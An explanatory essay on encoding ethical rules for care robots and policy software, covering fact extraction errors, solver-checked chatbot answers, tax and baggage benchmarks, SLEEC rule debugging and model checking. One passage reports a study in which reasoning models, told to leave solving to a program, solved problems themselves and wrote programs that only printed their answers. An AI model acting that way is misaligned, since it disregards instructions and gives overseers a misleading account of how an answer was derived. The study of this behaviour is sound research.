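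Townsend and colleagues would involve many more people, including users, carers, advocacy groups, lawyers, community leaders and members of the public. They think consultation makes the rules legitimate but won't necessarily produce agreement, and may expose deeper disagreement than anyone expected. Handing the problem to a machine wouldn't end the dispute either, because people would argue about the machine's legitimacy instead. They call their method a proof of concept and accept that some moral conflicts have no resolution.

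That leaves open how a group should decide when it can't agree. Suppose Rosa wants the robot to wait ten minutes after a fall before it calls anyone, her daughter wants an immediate call, and the care home wants whatever its insurer requires. The ALMI process handles an impasse by cancelling the project, which its designers count as a good outcome if the alternative is a robot that violates people's norms. But cancelling also leaves someone who falls without a robot to call for help. The designers list as unsolved problems how stakeholders could better negotiate a ranking of values and how they could tell when to stop.

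A family in Lyon that thinks the income limit in benefits software is unfair knows which legislators set it and can vote against them, but nobody elected the people who chose ALMI's four minutes. Dividing the decisions according to whom they affect could close some of this gap. How long the robot waits after a fall mostly concerns Rosa, so while she has the capacity to decide, she should choose the setting, within whatever the law requires. The smoke alarm concerns everyone in the building, so she should not be able to switch that rule off. Her refusal of medicine is harder because the dispute is partly about whether she is fit to decide today, and neither Rosa nor the company that sold the robot should be the only judge of that.

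## Turning scenes and documents into facts a reasoner can use

Even if Rosa, her daughter and the care home agree on every rule, the robot has to establish whether Rosa has fallen and whether she has refused help. In a robot, sensors and learned software turn a scene into statements for the reasoner, such as "Rosa is on the floor". In software that makes decisions about people, a language model can do the same with an application, a letter or a chat message. In both cases, the reasoner treats the statements it receives as true.

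### Facts from sensors

A trained classifier converts a camera image into a probability, say 0.8, that somebody is lying on the floor. Rules need a statement that is either true or false, so a designer has to pick a threshold. The program records a fall if the threshold is 0.7 but not if it is 0.9. Once it has recorded the fall, the rules can't distinguish a doubtful detection from a near-certain one.

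Because emergencies are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector checks once a minute, catches 95% of falls and raises a false alarm in only 1 of every 1,000 checks when nobody has fallen. If Rosa falls once in ten days, the detector makes 14,400 checks and produces about 14 false alarms and one real alarm. The statement "Rosa has fallen" would be false about 14 times out of 15. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more real falls.

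Errors also accumulate when a rule has several conditions. If a rule has five conditions and the robot detects each one correctly 95% of the time, it gets all five right only about 77% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Adding a second sensor or having the robot ask Rosa aloud would reduce these errors more than any improvement to the rules.

### Facts from documents

*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) describes a hybrid system from IBM that separates reading from reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 translates a written policy into a logic program once and lists the facts the program will need. For each new query, another language model fills in that list without access to the policy. A solver then derives the decision.

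One of their test queries concerns a passenger flying from Wuhan to Portland. The smallest model, Granite-4.1 8B, recorded the route as "U.S." when it should have recorded "China". The rest of the derivation was valid:

1. The route is "U.S." (the wrong fact).
2. Domestic baggage fees apply to that route (the airline's rule).
3. The passenger owes $2,249 in total.

With the right route, the same rules give $2,314. The solver couldn't detect the mistake, because "U.S." is a valid value for a route and nothing else in the list contradicted it. In a tax case, the same model copied business receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, and this $200 error changed the final result by $1,956.

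### Why "harm" is harder to detect than "door open"

Some facts are close to measurements. Under one rule in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), an in-car assistant closes any window more than 20% open when the air conditioning comes on. The software reads each window's position and compares it with 20%. A door switch is even simpler, and an engineer can test it by opening the door a thousand times.

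Harm isn't visible in the same way, because to establish that pressing a medicine on Rosa would harm her, a program has to predict what would happen, compare that with what would happen otherwise, and decide how much distress counts as harm. Consent depends on events the robot may not have witnessed, such as what a nurse told Rosa, whether she understood it and whether anyone put pressure on her. As with ALMI's record of assent, a spoken "yes" doesn't establish any of these things.

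"Reasonable" is even harder, because it describes how someone should behave. A classifier that outputs "the delay was reasonable" has already made the judgment that was supposed to come from applying the rules. Such a classifier is also hard to test, because engineers can only compare its output with people's opinions, which may differ.

Nair and colleagues found that a solver adds little when facts involve this kind of judgment. They asked four models whether workplace messages complied with a personnel policy, which includes rules such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs. The models were right 95% or 96% of the time when they answered directly, and between 93% and 97% with the solver. The rules were so simple that once a model had interpreted a message, there was almost nothing left for the solver to derive. In one error, Granite classified a message as a breach of the rules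 when it was a reminder that they forbid vaping before meetings.

A partial remedy is to replace a broad concept with narrower questions. For compliance reviews, *PolicyGuard* (2026) turns each term in a formal rule into a true-or-false question about the document. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) combines such questions with ordinary code. In one of its tasks, a customer-service agent should pass a case to a person once the customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times. A model can judge whether two messages raise the same problem, and code can count how many times the customer has raised it.

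Mazza and Levi work for Plurai, the company that developed SCOPE. On their four tasks, SCOPE's programs scored between 0.78 and 0.90 when the open model Qwen3-235B answered the narrow questions, while GPT-5.5 scored between 0.82 and 0.94 when it judged each case as a whole. The two differed more in consistency. Over five runs of one task, GPT-5.5 changed its verdict at least once in 37% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for SCOPE's programs. Consistency matters for fairness because two people in the same position should get the same decision.

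Narrower questions would also help somewhat with consent. "Did the nurse mention the side effects?" is much easier to answer from a transcript than "Did Rosa consent?". But somebody still has to judge whether Rosa understood, and a model making that judgment can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes how the service works and how well it performed in tests.

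#### From a policy to a verdict

The first stage is formalisation, which translates the policy into logic. A language model goes through the document passage by passage, writing variables, such as "isLowSeason", and rules that connect them. Other software merges variables that appear to mean the same thing. The company's experts can then vet the result, though this step is optional. They get automatic warnings about contradictory rules, read the rules in structured English and run test questions.

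In the second stage, three language models separately translate the chatbot's question and answer into premises P and a conclusion C. Two translations can look different and still mean the same thing, so a solver compares what follows from them. The confidence in a claim is the share of the translations that imply "if P then C" without contradicting P. By default, the service reports the answer as ambiguous unless all three do.

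If the translations agree, the solver compares the claim with M, the formalised policy:

- The answer is valid if C follows from M and P.
- It is invalid if the opposite of C follows from M and P.
- It is undetermined if neither follows. The service calls this result "satisfiable".
- The premises are impossible if they contradict M.

#### The park-admission example

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount but pay a $10 fee to process it. Visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents each, in batches of five. Each credit counts as a dollar towards the admission price, and credits can cover up to half of that price. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to whatever the visitor spends.

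A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot tells her that she doesn't have enough. That seems right at first:

- Without credits, she pays 60% of $37.50, which is $22.50, plus the $10 fee. Tax brings the $32.50 to $35.75, which is 35 cents too much.
- With credits, the price is 75% of $37.50 plus $10, or $38.125. She covers $15 of it with credits that cost her $9 and pays the other $23.125 in cash. Tax brings the $32.125 to about $35.34, which she can afford.

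The service reports the chatbot's answer as undetermined and gives both cases. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 each accepted the answer as valid, so the solver helped here.

Even so, the chatbot's "no" should count as wrong, not "undetermined", because the woman asked whether she *can* visit and there is a way to pay within her budget. The translation left open whether she buys credits, so the solver found that she might or might not get in. All three models translated the question this way, so the comparison gave the translation full confidence. Comparing redundant translations reveals disagreements but can't detect a misreading that all the models share.

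#### How reliable the approvals are

An and colleagues tested the service on ConditionalQA-logic, a set of 563 questions and answers about policy documents. They built the set from an existing collection by removing conditions from correct answers, reversing claims or merging contradictory claims. They ran each case three times using policies that nobody had vetted, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

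The service approved 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, along with 10 wrong ones. The paper reports this as 99.4% soundness and 14.9% recall, which is the share of correct answers that the service approved.

Soundness has an unusual meaning here. Logicians call an argument sound if it is valid and its premises are true, which is the sense in which *SymbolLKG* (2026) warns that a symbolic engine can't guarantee soundness. An and colleagues define it as one minus the number of wrong approvals divided by *all* decisions, including those in which the service approved nothing:

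1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

A checker that approves nothing scores 100% on this measure, and one that approves everything scores 67%, because two-thirds of the test answers were correct. A customer who has received an approved answer needs to know what share of approvals are wrong. In the test, 10 out of 179 were, or about one in 18.

The same test included language models acting as judges, with no logic involved:

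| Checker | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges, all must agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 98.2% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as sole judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% | 55.0% |

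Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved more than three times as many correct answers as the full service, and its approvals were only slightly more likely to be wrong. There were so few wrong approvals that the difference in error rate could easily be chance. The service's high soundness score therefore comes mostly from approving very little.

Redundant translation also looks less effective in these figures than its effect on soundness suggests. Requiring three matching translations removed 17 wrong approvals but also 148 right ones. About 10% of the removed approvals were wrong, compared with 8% of all approvals under a single translation, so disagreement between translators was only a weak sign of error.

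An and colleagues argue that withholding approval is not a failure, because the chatbot can then revise its answer or pass the question to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The service both gave the feedback and judged the revised answers, so the increase is weak evidence that those answers were correct. Better evidence comes from 14 questions in the original collection that its documents can't answer. After up to ten rounds of revision, the service had approved an answer to only one of them, while the three language-model judges had approved nine.

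The answer key may also contain errors. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public test sets and found a wrong reference answer in the part of ConditionalQA that Amazon's researchers adapted. Each case counts three times in Amazon's results, so one mislabelled case could account for three of the ten wrong approvals.

#### What vetting adds

In a small test on Ryanair's refund policy, the service approved 11 correct answers and 2 wrong ones before experts vetted the rules. After the experts spent several hours vetting them, it approved 20 of the 44 correct answers and no wrong ones. Only about a third of the 62 test questions were new to the vetting process, so the improvement may partly come from having vetted the rules on the other questions.

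Exceptions caused a recurring problem. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and only later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The automatic translation didn't link the exceptions to the rule and produced two contradictory rules, so the service classified an ordinary case as impossible.

The choice of logic may contribute to such problems. Amazon uses an SMT solver, which works with ordinary logic and arithmetic. Answer set programming has a built-in way to express rules that hold unless the program can derive an exception. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) compares the two on a test of reasoning with exceptions. Language models got 92.9% right when they wrote answer set programs and 35.8%, barely better than guessing, when they wrote for an SMT solver. The SMT solver did better on large logic puzzles,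 with 84.0% right compared with 75.2%.

### Tests on taxes, baggage fees and legal appeals

#### DeonticBench

DeonticBench is the largest of these tests. Its 6,232 tasks include 5,314 yes-or-no questions on state housing law, 376 tasks on federal tax, 300 on airline baggage fees and 242 on immigration appeals. Dou and colleagues evaluated eight general-purpose models on 251 of the hardest tasks. On tax calculations, o3 had the best result, scoring 44% when it wrote Prolog without examples. On housing law, every model scored higher when it wrote Prolog than when it answered directly, but none scored above 47 out of 100. Random guessing would score about 50 if "yes" and "no" were equally common.

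Dou and colleagues also examined why GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on the cases that none of them ever solved through Prolog. On tax calculations, the most common cause was a wrong fact, such as a person's filing status or dependents. Wrong facts caused 42% of failures when the models had examples to follow and 52% when they didn't. In housing law, where the questions contain few facts, more than 90% of failures came from applying the wrong rule. Most baggage failures were arithmetic errors. Better fact extraction would therefore help much more with tax calculations than with housing law.

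#### The tax study

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Financial Reasoning*, tested several ways of calculating a person's tax in 100 invented cases. A model could work out the answer directly from the statute. It could also write a Prolog program containing both the rules and the facts, in which case a program that failed to run within ten seconds counted as a refusal to answer. In a third method, people had already coded the statutes by hand, and the model translated only the facts of the case, with five similar cases as examples. GPT-5's results were:

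| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | 24% |
| Direct, run twice, answers must match | 73 | 9 | 18 | 11% |
| Prolog, model writes rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | 20% |
| Prolog, hand-coded statutes | 86 | 9 | 5 | 9% |

When GPT-5 had to write the rules itself, it gave 23 fewer right answers with Prolog than without it, and the answers it did give were only slightly more reliable. Asking GPT-5 the same question twice and discarding mismatches worked better, without a solver. The solver was most useful once people had coded the law, which takes the kind of work described earlier for French benefits. The older o3, however, did better with Prolog, getting 75 cases right when it wrote its own rules and 56 when it answered directly.

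Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what errors would cost. They counted any overpaid tax in full, a 20% penalty on large underpayments, and $270 for each refusal, which is what an average American spends on filing. The estimate for GPT-5 was $299 a case when it answered directly, $123 when it used Prolog it had written itself, and $16 when it used hand-coded statutes. The $299 figure has a margin of error of $288 because a few very large mistakes dominate it. Still, the size of an error can matter as much as the number of errors, since a taxpayer who gets a refusal can spend an afternoon on the return or pay an accountant, while a confident mistake can cost thousands of dollars.

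#### Policy-as-logic

Besides the personnel policy, Nair and colleagues tested their system on 300 baggage questions, 300 tax questions and 216 questions about whether basketball trades break salary rules. They compared it with giving a model the whole policy and asking for the answer, either with no worked example or with one. The table shows the percentage of exactly right answers for the largest and smallest of their four models, using whichever direct prompt worked better:

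| Task | GPT-OSS-120B, direct | GPT-OSS-120B, with solver | Granite-4.1 8B, direct | Granite-4.1 8B, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | 38 | 100 | 1 | 61 |
| Income tax | 10 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Basketball trades | 25 | 48 | 32 | 36 |
| Personnel policy | 95 | 96 | 96 | 93 |

With the solver, Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B scored within six points of GPT-OSS-120B on every task. The system was much less sensitive to wording. When the researchers rephrased each baggage question in six ways, for example in a frustrated tone or with misleading context, GPT-OSS-120B got 98% right with the solver and 27% with neither the solver nor an example. A baggage query with the solver used about a tenth as much text as a direct prompt, because the model didn't have to read the policy each time.

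The tax results suggest a different bottleneck. All four models scored exactly 31% with the solver, and their scores also matched at each of three difficulty levels. Because they shared one logic program, the most likely explanation is that Claude Opus 4.7 left gaps when it translated the tax rules, in which case better fact extraction would not have helped. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translated policies have gaps.

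In 94 of the baggage cases, the solver found more than one permissible answer, because the airline's policy doesn't specify which bag travels free. The designers instructed the solver to choose the answer that costs the passenger least, but an airline could reverse that by changing one line.

The comparison with models that write code is weak. Nair and colleagues cite DeonticBench scores of 0% to 40% on baggage fees, but these exclude results with worked examples, such as the much higher o3 score mentioned earlier.

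### Whether a solver still improves accuracy

With models from late 2026, most of the accuracy gain seems to come from running code, and there is little evidence that a logic solver adds to it. Xiao and Cai gave three recent models the same 300 tax questions to answer directly, without tools. Gemma 4 31B got 195 right (65%), Haiku 5.5 got 209 (70%) and GPT-6 Luna got 241 (80%). All three scored more than double the 31% that policy-as-logic achieved with older models. The scoring was more lenient, because it accepted answers close to the reference figure, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

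Some of the reference answers were wrong because the program that generated them did not apply the instruction to enter zero when a subtraction gives a negative number. Xiao and Cai corrected this, which changed 27 of the 300 answers and raised the models' scores to 220, 224 and 261.

*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on complete US tax returns for 2025. GPT-6 got 38% of returns entirely right unaided and 66% with web search. When it translated the tax forms into code beforehand, the code got 95% right, and 100% after a round of automatic repairs against sample returns. Claude Opus 5.5 got 40% right unaided, 52.5% with code, and 95% after it debugged that code. The percentages imply that the unaided models were tested on about 50 returns and the code on about 40, so the comparison is approximate, but that difference can't explain such a large gain.

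The code was in Lean, a language that mathematicians use for proofs, but here it only calculated each box on the form. The test supplied every taxpayer's details as structured data. It is therefore good evidence of how well a model can translate the rules into code, but it did not test whether a model can extract the right facts from unsorted receipts.

A solver's remaining advantage is that people can check how it reached an answer. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compares three approaches to legal reasoning and finds that a language model working through formal logic by itself is the most accurate. But the model adds assumptions that are not in the text, whereas a solver derives only what follows from the stated premises.

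That advantage depends on the program representing the law and the case faithfully, which a correct answer doesn't guarantee. Xiao and Cai found a reference program in DeonticBench that calculates tax exemptions for Alice, whose father, Bob, is her dependant. She should get $2,000 for herself and $2,000 for him. The program omits Alice and counts Bob twice, which also gives $4,000. The program would pass a test that checks only the total, but it would give the wrong exemption to a taxpayer with no dependants.

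A model can also work out the answer itself and write a program that merely repeats it. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models to translate scheduling, planning and logic problems into programs. The models had instructions to leave the solving to the program, yet in 85% of cases they did at least some of it in their written reasoning. About 9% of the programs that ran took part or all of their answer from that reasoning. Of these, 47 only printed the model's answer, so they repeated any error in it.

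Warning the models against this reduced the behaviour by only a quarter, while hiding the problem's values until the program ran reduced it by 97% with no loss of accuracy. Policy-as-logic protects its rules in a similar way, because Claude Opus 4.7 writes them before seeing anyone's case.

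## Checking the rules and the program by proof

Before anyone builds a robot, software can search its rules for mistakes. A second check can then show whether the design of its control program follows those rules. Both checks use proof, so their results hold for every case the robot's description allows.

### Four faults in a set of rules

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define the faults in terms of histories. A history lists what happens and when, and what the robot's sensors read at each moment. A set of rules permits some histories and forbids the rest.

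Rules conflict if the robot can't obey all of them. Some conflicts occur every time a rule applies. For example, one rule might require the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, while another forbids it to open them until 40 minutes after the request. Other conflicts occur only in particular situations, which makes them harder for people to spot.

A rule is redundant if removing it would permit nothing new. Suppose a robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is underdressed. A second rule, with the same exception, requires it to signal immediately that it will open them, and a third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. The 30-minute rule is redundant, but it would not be if the third rule allowed 40 minutes. Redundancy does no immediate harm, but someone may later change one rule, forget the others and create a conflict.

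A set of rules is over-restrictive if it prevents a robot from doing something it is meant to do. Suppose a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a user's fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It then has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can't keep the user company for half an hour, even if its designers want it to.

A set of rules is insufficient if it permits something it should prevent. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that allows a robot 300 seconds to call the emergency services after a smoke alarm. If the people who wrote the rules consider a delay of more than a minute unacceptable, this rule is too weak.

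LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool that applies these definitions, translates the rules into logic and has a solver search for a particular kind of history. The solver either finds one or proves that none exists:

| Fault | The solver searches for a history that... | There is a fault if it finds | What people get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict whenever a rule applies | obeys every rule and triggers this one | none | The clashing rules |
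| Conflict in some situations | breaks no rule so far, but triggers a rule whose response other rules block | one | The history and the clashing rules |
| Redundancy | obeys all the other rules and breaks this one | none | The rules that make this one unnecessary |
| Over-restriction | obeys every rule and achieves a stated purpose | none | The rules that prevent it |
| Insufficiency | obeys every rule and includes a stated concern | one | The history |

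When the solver proves that no history exists, LEGOS-SLEEC works back through the proof and highlights the phrases the proof depends on, so a lawyer or carer doesn't have to read any logic. The search for conflicts in particular situations is incomplete because it covers only cases where other rules directly block a response.

The other main tool, SLEEC-TK, compares rules two at a time. Getir Yaman and colleagues treat each rule as a process, run two of them side by side and use a model checker to search for a deadlock. In one of their examples, the firefighting drone must fly home within a minute if its battery is critical and the temperature is below 25°C, but must not fly home for five minutes after sounding its alarm. The model checker found a case in which the battery becomes critical and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds, the drone has reached its deadline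 for flying home but is still forbidden to do so. Comparing pairs keeps each check small, and the experts who tried it found pairs easier to deal with than a whole set. But comparing pairs would miss the curtain redundancy, which depends on two other rules together.

Fuzzy rules need similar checks. In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) turn the rules into a network that links each rule's conditions to its conclusion. They then search the network for contradictions, redundancies, circular reasoning and conditions that nothing in the system can supply. A rule with such a condition never applies, even though it may look like a safeguard.

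### Repairing the ALMI rules

The rules for ALMI, the home robot whose designers turned respect for autonomy into a rule about assent, contain both a conflict and an over-restriction. R2 requires an emergency call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. R3 requires one within four minutes of a fall, but if the user doesn't assent, it forbids a call for four minutes. Two events are enough to make these rules clash:

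1. At minute 0, the user falls and refuses help. R3 forbids a call until minute 4.
2. At minute 1, the smoke alarm sounds. R2 requires a call by minute 3.

R3 bans the call for the whole period in which R2 requires it, so the robot will break a rule whatever it does. If the alarm sounded at minute 3 instead, the robot could wait for the ban to end at minute 4 and still call by minute 5.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* proposes shortening the ban to one minute, which would let the robot call between minutes 1 and 3. This works when the fall comes first, but can fail when the alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0, so R2 requires a call by minute 2. If the user falls and refuses help at minute 1½, before the robot has called, the ban lasts until minute 2½, which is after the deadline.

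The shorter ban also has a moral drawback, because the robot now respects a conscious user's refusal of help for one minute instead of four, even when there is no fire. Letting a smoke alarm override the ban would avoid both problems. ALMI's designers describe such an override for the software that runs on the robot, but they didn't write it into the repaired rule.

The over-restriction is more dangerous. The robot's record of assent, humanAssents, is false both for a user who refuses help and for one who is unconscious. If the user is unconscious, R3 forbids a call for four minutes, and no rule requires one after that. LEGOS-SLEEC can detect that the rules defeat one of the robot's purposes, getting help for an unresponsive person on the floor.

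The solver can't find this fault unaided. Somebody has to think of an unconscious user, state the purpose, and state that an unresponsive person can't assent. Without that last statement, the solver treats unconsciousness and assent as unrelated, so it could find a history in which an unconscious user assents, and report no fault.

With both changes, the repaired rule, R3′, works as follows:

- If the user is on the floor, the robot must call for help within four minutes.
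- If she is responsive but doesn't assent, this duty lapses and the robot must not call for one minute.

An unconscious user now gets a call within four minutes. But to follow the rule, the robot must be able to tell whether the user is responsive, which it couldn't do before. It could ask "Are you okay?" and use learned perception software to check for a reply.

### What the checks have found

Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including ALMI, a dressing robot, a hospital triage system and a drone that detects tree disease. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a psychologist and three engineers, wrote 233 rules for these systems, between 15 and 39 for each, and reviewed them by hand.

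LEGOS-SLEEC then found faults in all nine sets, taking 20 to 46 seconds per set on a laptop. It found 20 conflicts that arise in particular situations, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restriction and 38 of insufficiency. The total is 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The rule-writers dismissed six further warnings of insufficiency, which arose because they had described a concern too broadly.

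The rule-writers had missed all these faults in their own review. Each conflict was easy to overlook because it depended on only two or three sensor readings out of 20 or more. But over half of the faults were insufficiencies, which the solver could find only because a person had first described the concern. The rule-writers also co-authored the paper, although they did not help develop the tool, and the study had no control group.

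A solver can also miss a conflict between rules if it isn't told how their terms are related. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and Getir Yaman, 2024) describes a system that must mute its notifications when its battery is low and must also send the user a warning. The solver treats muting notifications and sending a warning as unrelated, so it finds no conflict.

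To fill such gaps, the researchers had GPT-4 suggest how the events and conditions in the nine systems were related. Reviewers without a technical background accepted 53 of its 103 suggestions. With those 53 added, LEGOS-SLEEC found 13 more faults: 7 redundancies and 6 rules that caused a conflict every time they applied. The original check had found no conflicts of that kind. A newer model would probably make better suggestions, but people would still have to review them, because a wrong one can produce a false conflict or hide a real fault.

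The same study suggests that people miss many faults when they check rules by hand. A lawyer and a doctor wrote 57 rules for a robot that helps people with dementia and checked them without software. LEGOS-SLEEC later found 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies in those rules. A philosopher and a psychologist used the software from the start and finished with 26 rules for the same robot and no remaining faults, but their method took at least twice as long. Each group had only two people, so some of the difference may come from who they were.

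Kolyakov and colleagues tested whether people can use the tool's reports. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each used an older version of LEGOS-SLEEC on some systems and a newer one on others. To explain a conflict, the older version displayed 15 or 21 sensor readings, of which people used at most three, while the newer version displayed three. With the newer version, people took on average 43% less time to understand and resolve a conflict, and 52% less for an insufficiency. Part of the gain came from a feature that completes rules as people type. The researchers recorded how long the repairs took but not whether they were right.

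### Checking the program

A robot's program can break its rules even when the rules themselves have no faults. Engineers can describe the program in RoboChart, a language for drawing robot control software as states with timed transitions between them. SLEEC-TK translates the drawing and a rule into the same mathematical notation. A model checker then searches for a sequence of events that the program could produce but the rule forbids.

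ALMI's designers illustrate this with a design in which engineers have mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The model checker returns this counterexample:

1. The robot is fetching ingredients for a meal when the user falls.
2. Three minutes later, it abandons the ingredients.
3. After two more minutes, the user assents and the robot calls for help.

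The call comes five minutes after the fall, a minute later than R3 allows. The engineers have to change the design so that a fall interrupts the fetching.

Getir Yaman and colleagues found a mistake in the dressing robot that involved two tasks at once. The engineers had required every call to support to go through within a minute. But after the robot abandons an attempt to dress someone, a rule gives the user two minutes to agree to another attempt before the robot calls support. If the user had fallen just before, the design required a call at a time when the rule forbade it. An expert decided that the one-minute deadline was too strict. Relaxing the deadline removes the contradiction but could delay help for a user who has fallen.

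These checks covered only the rules about abilities that the drawings included, which were 5 of the 16 for the dressing robot and 2 of the 9 for the drone. Each robot's design broke one of the rules checked. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) presents the full method, from writing the rules to checking the design, and again demonstrates it on a dressing robot.

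Another approach is to check the program's code instead of a drawing. It works for agents that programmers write in terms of beliefs, goals and plans. Such an agent turns sensor readings into beliefs, such as "there is an obstacle ahead", and chooses a plan that suits its beliefs and goals. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) recommends this design for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores, with learned software confined to narrower jobs such as recognising objects in images.

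Programmers can write an agent of this kind in a language called Gwendolen and check it with AJPF, a model checker that examines every way the code can run. AJPF can prove, for example, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination. For a robot in a waste store, engineers might want to prove that it never chooses a route it believes is too close to a drum. Because AJPF checks the code that the robot will run, the proof doesn't depend on the program matching a drawing. The check happens before deployment, so it doesn't slow the robot down. According to Dyoub and Lisi, researchers have also rebuilt a consequence engine, which simulates each possible action and picks the best, as an agent that AJPF can check.

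### Checking throughout training

All these methods need explicit rules or an explicit program, and a language model has neither. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose using formal checks in training such models. Developers would write values such as truthfulness and privacy as properties that software can check, and give each a priority. During training, a symbolic reasoner would compare the actions open to the model. The model would learn from the results as good and bad examples, and a human teacher would decide any ties.

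To compare two actions, the reasoner starts at the highest priority and moves down until one action violates fewer properties at that level than the other. It prefers the action with fewer violations there. Suppose an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth would endanger a life, a violation with priority 100, while lying would violate truthfulness, which has priority 50. The reasoner therefore prefers the lie, even though nobody wrote an exception for attackers.

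Drechsler and Plump have written the comparison as a short program but have not yet trained a model with it. Training on the comparison's results could make a model more likely to respect a property, but would not prove that it always does. They consider it unrealistic to verify the inner workings of a large language model with current techniques, and instead suggest proving properties of the parts around it, such as its use of tools and memory.

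### What a proof leaves open

A proof about a RoboChart drawing applies to the robot only as far as the two match. In SLEEC rules, for instance, the answer to a question such as whether the user assents is always available immediately, but a real robot has to ask, wait and interpret what it hears while the four minutes are running. Software can generate code from a checked drawing, which removes one source of error, but the proof still doesn't cover the speech recognition, the motors or the phone connection.

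The proof also assumes that sensor readings are correct. If ALMI's user is unconscious and the robot mistakes sound from the television for her reply, it records that she is responsive and has not assented. R3′ then forbids a call for a minute and doesn't require one afterwards. No help comes, even though the robot has obeyed every rule and the proofs remain valid. AJPF has the same limitation, because it can prove what an agent will do given its beliefs but not that the beliefs are true.

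A proof also cannot establish that the rules are morally adequate. Drechsler and Plump's program treats non-discrimination as a strict rule but not protection of life, so if one action discriminates and another endangers a life, it will choose the one that endangers a life. A proof that the program always follows its priorities would still hold. Drechsler and Plump offer the ranking only as an illustration, but a hospital could adopt a similar one without noticing this consequence. A solver could reveal it if somebody described the case as a concern, and people would then have to decide whether it was acceptable. The rule-writers in Feng and colleagues' study faced such a decision when they debated whether it was bad for patients to be able to disconnect their own health sensors.

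Size is a more practical limit. On a large server, SLEEC-TK needed up to 38 minutes to check 21 rules for the dressing robot for conflicts and redundancy. When every deadline was made eight times longer, the redundancy check did not finish within six hours. Sensor readings can change at every step, so each extra unit of time multiplies the number of cases. Getir Yaman and colleagues, who ran these tests, expect a robot to need tens of rules, not hundreds, which is plausible for a machine with one job. A household robot that cooks, cleans and watches for falls could need many more. Its developers could check each job separately, but they would miss conflicts between jobs, such as a cooking rule that keeps the robot at a hot stove while another rule sends it to a user who has fallen.

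## Testing moral judgments and whole systems before deployment

A program can follow its rules perfectly and still give answers that most people would reject, so its developers need to test the answers as well as the logic. The simplest method is to give the same cases to the program and to people, and count how often the program's answers match theirs.

### Agreement with ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth, their program for learning principles from cases, with what they called an Ethical Turing Test. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation passes for a person's. An ethicist and the program each choose the better action in each dilemma, and the program passes if a "significant number" of its choices match the ethicist's. Anderson and Anderson didn't define that number.

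The test had 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: reminding patients to take medication, deciding whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and taking control of a car from its driver. About 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from, and the rest were new to it. Five ethicists, one of whom had worked on the project, took the test. Their answers matched GenEth's 123 times out of 140, or 88%. The project's own ethicist agreed with GenEth on every question, and the other four agreed 95 times out of 112, or 85%. The ethicist who disagreed most matched GenEth on 21 of the 28 questions. There was no question on which a majority of the ethicists disagreed with GenEth.

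The 88% figure weights all disagreements equally, so a dispute over whether a car should correct slight speeding counts as much as one over whether it should brake for a pedestrian. The most contested domain was the refusal of treatment. Anderson and Anderson play this down because they think an autonomous system is less likely to work in such a sensitive domain, but a wrong answer there can lead to a patient's death.

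The 88% overall agreement also does not establish how well GenEth handles new cases. About 11 questions were new, which makes 55 answers. Agreement on those answers could have been anywhere from 69%, if all 17 disagreements fell on them, to 100%, if none did. In the driving domain, only two of the eight questions were new.

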